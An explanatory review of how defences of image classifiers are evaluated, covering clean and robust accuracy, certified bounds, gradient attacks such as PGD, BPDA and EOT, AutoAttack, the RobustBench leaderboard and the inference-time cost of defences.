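# Comparing defences of vision models: clean accuracy, robust accuracy under non-adaptive and adaptive attacks, and inference time

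## What the accuracy and time figures mean

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to such alterations. *ADBM* (2024), a study of one defence, tested an undefended network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 97.02% of the test pictures when there was no attack and none under attack.

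A defence is any measure meant to keep a model's labels correct under attack. The best-known is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, each paired with its correct label. This produces a static model, meaning that the defence changes neither the inputs nor the weights at prediction time. Test-time defences change the input, the model or the output during prediction. Many of them are purifiers, which try to remove the attacker's changes from an image before it is classified.

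Papers on defences of vision models usually report up to four figures: accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under attacks that ignore the defence, accuracy under attacks designed to defeat it, and time per prediction. Each figure comes from a different experiment and can mislead in a different way.

### The attacker's budget and knowledge

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a lorry. Every robustness figure is therefore measured under a perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm that defines the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of each colour channel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and a common ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The two budgets are not interchangeable, because changing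 all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

Real attackers need not keep their changes to an image small. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call a threat model that assumes small changes highly limited. They still use it because it makes claims testable and because a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

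A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and how the defence works. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs, or craft images against another model that may also fool the target (a transfer attack). Carlini and colleagues take the white-box case as the standard, following the rule in cryptography that one should assume the attacker knows the system. A defence may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn anew for each prediction, but the attacker is assumed to know their distribution.

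### Two accuracies and two bounds

Let f stand for the whole defended system, cleaning step included, and let the test set hold n images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ. Write 1(…) for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1( f(xᵢ) = yᵢ )

robust accuracy at budget ε = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1( f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ )

The minimum in the second line equals 1 only if no permitted change δ produces an error. Leaving the image alone (δ = 0) is a permitted change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

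Nobody can try every δ for a network of useful size, so an attack searches for one that causes a misclassification. If it finds one, the network is not robust on that image, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. An imperfect attack therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The robust accuracies in most papers are such upper bounds, and they mean little without the name of the attack.

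A certificate works from the other side, by proving for a given image that no change within some radius can alter the label. The method that scales best to large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a tight mathematical footing. The smoothed classifier runs an ordinary base classifier on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label. If the top label has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other label at most p_B, the smoothed prediction cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

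R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice they set p_B = 1 − p_A, which leaves R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires the base classifier to give the same label to about 97.7% of the noisy copies.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certificate of at least r. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. The method may decline to certify an image that is in fact safe, so the figure is a lower bound. For one classifier, one norm and one budget:

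certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

With smoothing, the left-hand inequality has a small chance of being wrong, because sampling only estimates the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error per image. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and pursues deterministic certificates instead.

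Computing the lower bound takes a lot of time. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Their method trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single pass. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that ordinary smoothing with 2,000 passes per image reaches 56.08% certified accuracy at the small radius of 0.14. Their alternative needs only 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label, but its guarantee holds on average over many inputs rather than for each one.

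### How the attacks search

Nearly all strong white-box attacks use gradients. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier moves away from the right label, and computes how L responds to each pixel value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns this into a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. For the ℓ∞ norm it goes as follows:

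1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Run the image through the classifier and compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises L, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically tens to hundreds of times.

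Steps 2 to 4 in one line, with Π for the clipping:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) )

When Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at different places but at very similar loss values. They concluded that other gradient attacks would be unlikely to do much better. That holds only if an attack can use the gradient to find changes that raise the loss, and many defences prevent this.

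Suppose the defence first cleans the image with a function g and then applies a classifier h, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). If g rounds pixel values or compresses the picture, its gradient is zero or does not exist. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round this by treating the two directions of the computation differently. The attacker runs the real g and the real h forwards. On the way back, the attacker replaces g by a smooth stand-in. A good cleaner changes the image little, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which gives

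∇f(x) ≈ ∇h evaluated at g(x)

BPDA cleans the image, computes how the cleaned version should change to raise the loss, and applies that change to the uncleaned image. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step but works well enough over many steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on PixelDefend, an early purifier with a reported robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. Its designers had dismissed an attack through the whole system as too difficult and too computationally intensive. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's robust accuracy to 9%.

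The stand-in can also be too crude. Current purifiers often clean an image in a long chain of small random steps, which the identity function approximates poorly. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient instead. They store the image after each step and recompute the other intermediate values during the backward pass, which saves memory but requires more computation. Attacks using the exact gradients exposed weaknesses that attacks using approximate ones had missed.

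Randomness calls for another tool. If the defence resizes the image at random or adds noise, a gradient from one run fits only that run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over k independent runs with random draws r₁ to r_k:

∇E( f_r(x) ) ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇f_rⱼ(x)

A 2018 defence randomly resized and padded its input. Its designers had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce that to 0.0%. The number of random draws EOT needs varies. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. DiffPure's robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks stopped falling at five draws, but another type of attack needed twenty, which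 became the default.

### Attacking the whole defence

EOT dates from 2017 and BPDA from 2018, when it appeared in a study of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine appeared strong only because of what they named obfuscated gradients. Images that fool the model still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them. This can happen when a defence uses steps without a usable derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

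They therefore called an attempt at an adaptive attack a necessary part of any proposal for a defence. They defined an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model.

Researchers adopted adaptive evaluation faster than they learned to do it well. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences with some adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how the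 new one differed. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An accuracy figure labelled "adaptive" in a results table may therefore come from a weak attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle of defences and breaks, in which adversarial training has held up but scales poorly and lowers clean accuracy.

A reader cannot rerun every attack, but some results betray a failed search. Carlini and colleagues list these warning signs among others, several of them from the 2018 survey:

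- One gradient step fools the model more often than many steps do. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although it has less to go on.
- Random noise turns up fooling images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget brings no more successes, or a huge one fails to push accuracy down to guessing. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into plain grey, so no classifier can beat guessing there.
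- Doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, which means that the attack stopped too early.

Some evaluations still fail the last check. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on screenshots of web shops, continuing the attack to 180 steps with one restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. The check used only 20 pages, so the second drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

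Passing all the checks proves little. Carlini and colleagues say outright that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their list.

### Two meanings of "non-adaptive"

Papers use "non-adaptive attack" for two different experiments, and the resulting numbers do not measure the same thing.

In a zero-knowledge attack, the attacker does not know that a defence exists. They craft images on the undefended classifier and then feed them to the defended one. This tests only whether the defence disrupts perturbations made for the undefended classifier. A purifier that blurs the image slightly may do well on this test even if it is otherwise ineffective.

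In other papers, the attacker runs a standard attack with its default settings directly on the defended system. This is often AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The attack responds to the defence, but nobody has adjusted it to cope with missing gradients or random draws. It can be a severe test of a static model, but it may be a very weak one of a test-time defence.

Neither a gradient attack on the defended model nor a set of images transferred from another model is reliably the harder test. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences in the 2018 survey, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% on CIFAR-10 against a gradient attack that its designers had devised for it. Images crafted on a different, adversarially trained model lowered that to 67%, and a transfer attack that beats a direct one is the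 second warning sign in the list above. Athalye and colleagues then applied BPDA and got 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. A gap can also appear when nothing is wrong with the defence. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% against transferred images and 46% against white-box PGD, simply because transferred images are a less precise attack.

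Transfer figures are useful when the attacker really cannot see the system, and as a check on the white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues consider results against non-adaptive attacks of either kind very limited evidence of robustness.

### An invented example, and its error bars

A classifier with a purifier in front of it might correctly label 900 of 1,000 untouched test images. It might still label 700 correctly after a non-adaptive attack, crafted on the classifier alone, and 350 after an adaptive attack on the whole system. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error from the choice of test images is √(p(1−p)/n).

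| Measurement | Right, of 1,000 | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 900 | 90.0% | 0.9 points |
| Non-adaptive attack | 700 | 70.0% | 1.4 points |
| Adaptive attack | 350 | 35.0% | 1.5 points |

The robust accuracy in the middle row is calculated correctly, but reporting it alone would give twice the figure that the defence can support. Even 35% is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it. The standard error measures the variation from sampling test images, not the effect of attack quality, which here made a difference of 35 points.

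The denominator also differs between papers. Some include only the images that the system classified correctly before the attack. The last row would then be 350 out of 900, or 38.9%.

Next, suppose that the model misclassifies the cruder transferred versions of 20 of the 350 images that survived the adaptive attack. A real attacker may use whichever version works, so those 20 also count as lost, and robust accuracy is 33.0%. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to take the worst result for each image over all attacks, then average over images. Using only the single attack with the lowest average accuracy gives 35.0%, which overstates the defence's robustness. The 20 images also suggest that the adaptive attack could be stronger, since a good white-box attack should rarely fail on an image where a transfer attack succeeds.

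A randomised defence complicates the rule because it may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. An evaluator who runs an altered image repeatedly and counts the attack as successful after a single error will overstate the attack's strength. In some tests, by contrast, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system erred on all ten runs. Du and colleagues average the classifier's output over enough purified copies to make the answer stable. For one diffusion purifier, going from 1 copy to 50 raised clean accuracy from 85.69% to 92.94% and lowered robust accuracy from 40.20% to 35.29%. The two settings are effectively different classifiers, and the second needs 50 purifications per prediction.

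Sampling error grows as the test set shrinks. At 35% accuracy, the standard error is 2.1 points with 512 images and 6.0 points with 64. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or 12 points with 64 images, so 64 images are too few to distinguish a defence at 35% from one at 43%.

### Measuring inference time

Inference time is the average time the defended system needs to classify one image. Some papers report it in seconds, which is the figure users care about, but it becomes outdated as hardware changes. Others report how many times longer the defended system takes than the same classifier without the defence. Croce and colleagues report such multiples and caution that they depend on the architecture, the machine and the quality of the code.

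A third way is to count passes through the network. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass computes a gradient. One test-time defence that Croce and colleagues examined takes 20 gradient steps on each image before classifying it, for a total of 21 forward and 20 backward passes. If a backward pass takes as long as one to two forward passes, the expected slowdown is 41 to 61 times, and they measured 46. Pass counts do not depend on the machine, but they are misleading when the defence adds a second network much larger than the classifier, as diffusion purifiers do.

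Even the ratio between two methods' times can depend on the hardware. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed to compute a certificate by a factor of nearly ten in their general experiments, and by a factor of up to 494 on two small devices, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

Batch size affects the time per image because a graphics processor handles many images at once. If a batch of 100 takes half a second, the average is 5 milliseconds per image, but an image sent alone might take 40. The batch average is the useful figure for a server that sorts photographs overnight, while the time for one image is what matters in a car. The smoothing experiments of Cohen and colleagues suggest the same effect. Processing 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, or 1.1 milliseconds each, while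 a quick prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds each. Batch size also affects the accuracy of some defences, because they compare each image with the others in its batch. Croce and colleagues had to reduce the batch size of one such defence from 512 to 50 to fit it on a single processor, and noted that this might have weakened it.

### Why the time belongs next to the accuracy

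The most obvious reason to report inference time is that a slow defence may be impractical. If a defence makes every prediction a hundred times slower, a system that must react within a fraction of a second cannot use it, and a large service would need roughly a hundred times as many machines. The slowdown applies to every image, even though most images are harmless.

Inference time is also needed for fair comparisons. A purifier that multiplies the computation by 100 should be compared with the best static system that could run on the same computation, perhaps a much larger network or a vote among several networks. Croce and colleagues ask researchers to weigh gains in robustness against the computation they require, and sometimes there is no measurable gain. When *ADBM* cut the denoising steps of DiffPure from five to one, robust accuracy averaged over three kinds of attack went from 49.1%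 to 49.3%.

The third reason concerns the accuracy figures themselves. An adaptive attack has to run the defence, over and over, so a slow defence is expensive to test. Per image, the cost is roughly

attack steps × EOT draws × time for one defended pass,

where a pass means once forwards and once backwards through the whole system. *ADBM* uses 200 steps and 20 draws, or 4,000 passes per image. Suppose the bare classifier needs 5 milliseconds for a pass and the defence multiplies that by 100. One image then takes 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes, and 1,000 images take 23 days on one processor. The same 200 steps against the bare classifier, where there is no randomness to average out, would take about 17 minutes for all 1,000.

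Actual attacks have used computing time of this order. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier with only nine denoising steps took two days on two A100 GPUs. Another attack in the paper, which first had to train a network to imitate the purifier, took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Evaluators respond by reducing the number of steps, draws or test images. *MANI-Pure* (2025) attacks with 10 steps and 10 draws, which takes 100 passes instead of 4,000. *NADD* (2026) keeps 20 draws but reduces the steps from 200 on CIFAR-10 to 20 on ImageNet, and tests 512 images. *TARO* (2026) also normally uses 512 images, but uses 64, over three trials, for one especially slow attack. Evaluators make similar cuts for audio defences. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses 20 steps and 8 draws to save computation, and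 leaves one rival defence out of the adaptive test because each run of it takes three diffusion passes.

Testing on fewer images widens the error bars in both directions, by an amount that can be calculated. Using fewer attack steps or random draws makes robust accuracy look too high, by an amount that is unknown until someone runs the longer attack. Athalye and colleagues warned that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. A defence can also be so slow that it goes untested. *ADBM* leaves one competitor out of its comparison because that defence needs thousands of times as much computation for inference as DiffPure, more than the experimenters had available.

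## RobustBench: static classifiers under one standard attack

A static model computes the same function of the pixels on every run, so evaluators can rank static models by running the same attack on all of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack. Nearly all the models on it use some form of adversarial training, and researchers usually compare slower defences against its figures.

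### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness figures to the fixed step size and usual loss of ordinary PGD. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

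The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the right label y. Networks compute these probabilities from raw scores called logits. Suppose the logits for three labels are 10, 8 and 2, and the first label is right. Then p_y is about 0.88, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all three logits by 100 changes no prediction, but it makes the probabilities of the two wrong labels so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and PGD stalls even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

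Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. With z_y for the logit of the right label and z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ for the logits in descending order,

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

In the example, this is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25, with or without the factor of 100. It is positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

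1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label. There are nine runs, one for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that produces an error instead of the highest loss within ε. It also tries nine target labels.
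4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images where the previous ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Carlini and colleagues had recommended this worst-case rule for each image. Only the first two attacks are closely related, so a defence that happens to stop one of the four may still fail against another.

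### What happened to published results

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with unchanged settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which the original evaluators had obtained using 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

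Five of the CIFAR-10 results show where the losses came from. Two come from Carmon and colleagues (2019), who added unlabelled images to adversarial training, and Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), who studied how adversarially trained networks overfit. The other three are for a variant of adversarial training by Wang and Zhang (2019) and networks by Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020). All figures are robust accuracies in per cent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

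| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Rice | 58 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
| Wang and Zhang | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

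In the first three rows, APGD on cross-entropy roughly reproduces the published robust accuracy, so the drop comes from the targeted attacks rather than the better step size. These attacks lowered robust accuracy by three to five points for ordinary adversarial training, which still provides robustness, and halved it for Wang and Zhang's network. Combining all four attacks reduced that network's accuracy to 29.35%, compared with 31.19% under the strongest single attack.

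Pang's network is an extreme example of how a single attack can overestimate robustness. An evaluator using only APGD on cross-entropy would have measured a robust accuracy of 89.48% instead of zero. On Xiao's network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the gradient-free attack was the most effective.

### The columns and the warning flag

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this evaluation into a standing leaderboard. Its maintainers rerun AutoAttack on submitted models with a fixed ℓ∞ budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet evaluation uses a fixed set of 5,000 images. Repeating the evaluation with four random seeds changed the result for one CIFAR-10 network by only about 0.02 points.

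Each entry lists clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, "best known" robust accuracy, a flag for potentially unreliable results, any use of extra training data, the architecture, and the publication venue. "Best known" means the lowest accuracy found with any attack. Each attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and the lowest bound is the most informative. An early leader, an adversarially trained network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), had a clean accuracy of 92.23%, 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% as best known. The network's designers had added a targeted attack to AutoAttack, which fooled the network on two more images in 10,000.

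AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy left by the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points. The warning originated with Xiao's network, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points beyond the gradient attacks. A black-box attack beating white-box ones is a standard sign that the white-box results are unreliable. The benchmark's designers then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

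### Three entry conditions

A defence can enter only if it meets three conditions, each of which removes a known way for AutoAttack to fail.

The classifier's gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero. Three of the four attacks follow gradients, so only Square Attack would meaningfully test a model that rounds its input. An evaluator could use BPDA to make the gradient attacks work, but would have to choose a differentiable approximation for each new defence, so the evaluation would no longer be standard.

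RobustBench requires that the forward pass involve no randomness. Randomness changes the definition of robust accuracy and adds noise to the signals that both gradient and black-box attacks rely on. Averaging with EOT often helps but is not always enough. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomised defences, using 20 draws per gradient, and found lower robust accuracy than published in all nine cases they tried. The benchmark still excludes such defences, because success in those cases does not guarantee a reliable evaluation of other randomised defences.

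Finally, the model must not run an optimisation loop during prediction. An attacker would have to compute gradients through every step of the loop, which is difficult or extremely compute-intensive. Even against a static, mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one V100 processor, or about 4 seconds per image.

These conditions exclude some useful defences. Randomised smoothing, for example, fails the second condition, even though it comes with proofs of robustness. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that their rules may bias research towards the defences it accepts, and say they would relax the rules if there were a reliable standard way to evaluate the excluded types.

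### Leading entries

As of May 2026, the newest models in the downloadable list that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software dated from 2024. A network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ranked first on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A network from *Robust Principles* by Peng and colleagues (2023) ranked fourth, with 93.27% and 71.07%. An ordinary network in the same list had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

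On ImageNet, a transformer from *MIMIR* (2023) ranked first, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. It led the next entry by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000, which is too small a margin to show that it is more robust.

MeanSparse (2024), which modifies a trained network to make it more robust, appears six times in these lists. Each time, the modified network scores 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than an unmodified entry with the same architecture.

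The highest clean accuracies among the strong entries belong to ensembles. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined two finished networks without further training, an ordinary one g and a robust one h. The system mixes their probabilities as

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x), with α between ½ and 1.

The method relies on a finding by Bai and colleagues that many robust networks are much more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong. The ordinary network assigns all its probability to one label, and the robust network's top label replaces it only if that label leads by at least (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 for α = 0.6. On a clean image that confuses the robust network, the lead is small, so the ordinary network's label is kept. On an attacked image that the robust network still classifies correctly, the lead is usually large enough. A transformation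 with three adjustable parameters widens the difference between the leads in these two cases.

On CIFAR-10, the robust half of the ensemble is Peng's network. The ensemble has higher clean accuracy than that network alone (95.19% versus 93.27%) but lower robust accuracy (69.71% versus 71.07%). The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.87.

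Although the system is static, evaluating it still required an adaptive attack. A vote that goes entirely to one label does not change when the pixels change slightly, so it gives an attacker no gradient. Bai and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack to get round this, and the 69.71% in the list comes from that stronger attack.

### What a larger network costs

RobustBench has no column for inference time. Its model submission form has a field for the number of forward passes, which is 1 for an ordinary network, but one network may need fifty times as much computation per pass as another. Readers have to work out the computation from the architecture. Most CIFAR-10 entries are WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width, so a WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design.

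Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training takes about 7,822 operations per parameter for each training image, and that one step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step because each image first goes through a ten-step attack. If an ordinary step takes as much computation as three forward passes, a common rule of thumb, then one forward pass takes 7,822/27, or about 290, operations per parameter.

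The table applies this to four static networks and the ensemble. The first two come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang and colleagues (2023). The parameter counts of the first and fourth are extrapolated from related networks of known size. The estimate for MixedNUTS is the estimate for a WideResNet-70-16 plus 24.79%, the smallest increase Bai and colleagues report.

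| CIFAR-10 entry | Parameters | Operations per image | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 11 billion | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 77 billion | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 23 billion | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 365 million | 106 billion | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS | two networks | 97 billion or more | 95.19% | 69.71% |

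Wang's larger network gains 3.4 points of robust accuracy over the smaller one but needs seven times the computation. Bartoldson's smaller network does better than both, with the same training budget as Wang's larger network and less than a third of its computation per image. Wang's larger network was too big for that budget and was trained on too few images.

Designers can further reduce the compute needed for each prediction by choosing a network smaller than the one that takes the least compute to train. According to the scaling laws that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their training runs, halving the network from that size raises training compute by only about 10% for the same expected loss. This one-time increase saves compute on every prediction.

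Increasing a network's size alone may not improve its clean or robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues trained a larger network to match the parameters and computation of their ensemble, keeping the other training settings the same, and neither accuracy improved. A static network used as the baseline for a slow defence therefore needs training suited to its size.

Returns on training computation also diminish, and Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. This is partly because the attack makes some images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly show what their label says. Of the 2,629 images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network, they judged 727 invalid, including some that had become good pictures of something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The judges were three members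 of the research team and GPT-4, so the exact share is uncertain, but the finding undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 always preserves the true label.

### Robustness at more than one budget

A leaderboard score describes one value of ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure the whole curve with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the network err. If d(x) is the size of the smallest such change found for image x, then

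robust accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε,

and one set of searches gives the answer for every ε at once. At ε = 0 the curve starts at clean accuracy.

No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combined attacks into ensembles. Their algorithm started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack brought the greatest improvement per added pass. They built the ensembles using 17 defended networks, with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, and tested them on 13 other networks.

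Rankings depended on the perturbation budget ε. Rerunning AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10 moved 17 of 20 defences by at least five places. Some of this is unsurprising, since a ranking at a very small ε is close to a ranking by clean accuracy. Under the ℓ∞ norm, only one pair of defences changed places solely at budgets above the usual one. The choice of norm matters more than ε. The network that came first under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 fell into the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

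At the leaderboard's own ℓ∞ budgets, the new ensembles were slightly weaker than AutoAttack. With 12,000 passes, they left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average across the 13 test networks. This close agreement is only limited support for AutoAttack, because more than 60% of those passes went to a variant of its own APGD. Under ℓ2, the ensembles outperformed AutoAttack by 1.5 points on average.

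AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has fooled the network, so its average number of passes per image under ℓ∞ ranged from 192 on the weakest test network to 6,691 on one of the strongest. The new method makes the amount of computation easier to control because an evaluator can stop early. More passes can only lower a curve, so the evaluator can reject a new defence whose curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000.

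All the attacks in the ensembles need gradients. Scionis and colleagues say the ensembles would therefore give misleading results for defences with obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack can at least test these defences with Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

### The case for a separate attack on each defence

Tramèr and colleagues, however, concluded from their attacks on thirteen defences that evaluators have to design an attack for each defence by hand. Designers can also tailor a defence to a fixed attack, so it may end up resisting AutoAttack but few other attacks.

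Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that the defences broken by tailored attacks shared a few features, and that the entry conditions exclude models with them. They argue that a standard attack is mostly accurate for the remaining models. On the RobustBench website, they call adaptive evaluations very useful but time-consuming and impossible to standardise, and they invite outsiders to submit any that lower a score. The "best known" column records these results.

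The evidence suggests that AutoAttack measures the robustness of adversarially trained networks accurately. Extra attacks have typically changed the robust accuracy of the leading entries by hundredths of a point. Results from the 2026 attack ensembles, which rely heavily on a variant of APGD, also agree closely with AutoAttack's at the standard ℓ∞ budget. Xiao's network is a counterexample, because AutoAttack overstated its robustness by 11 points even though it met all three conditions.

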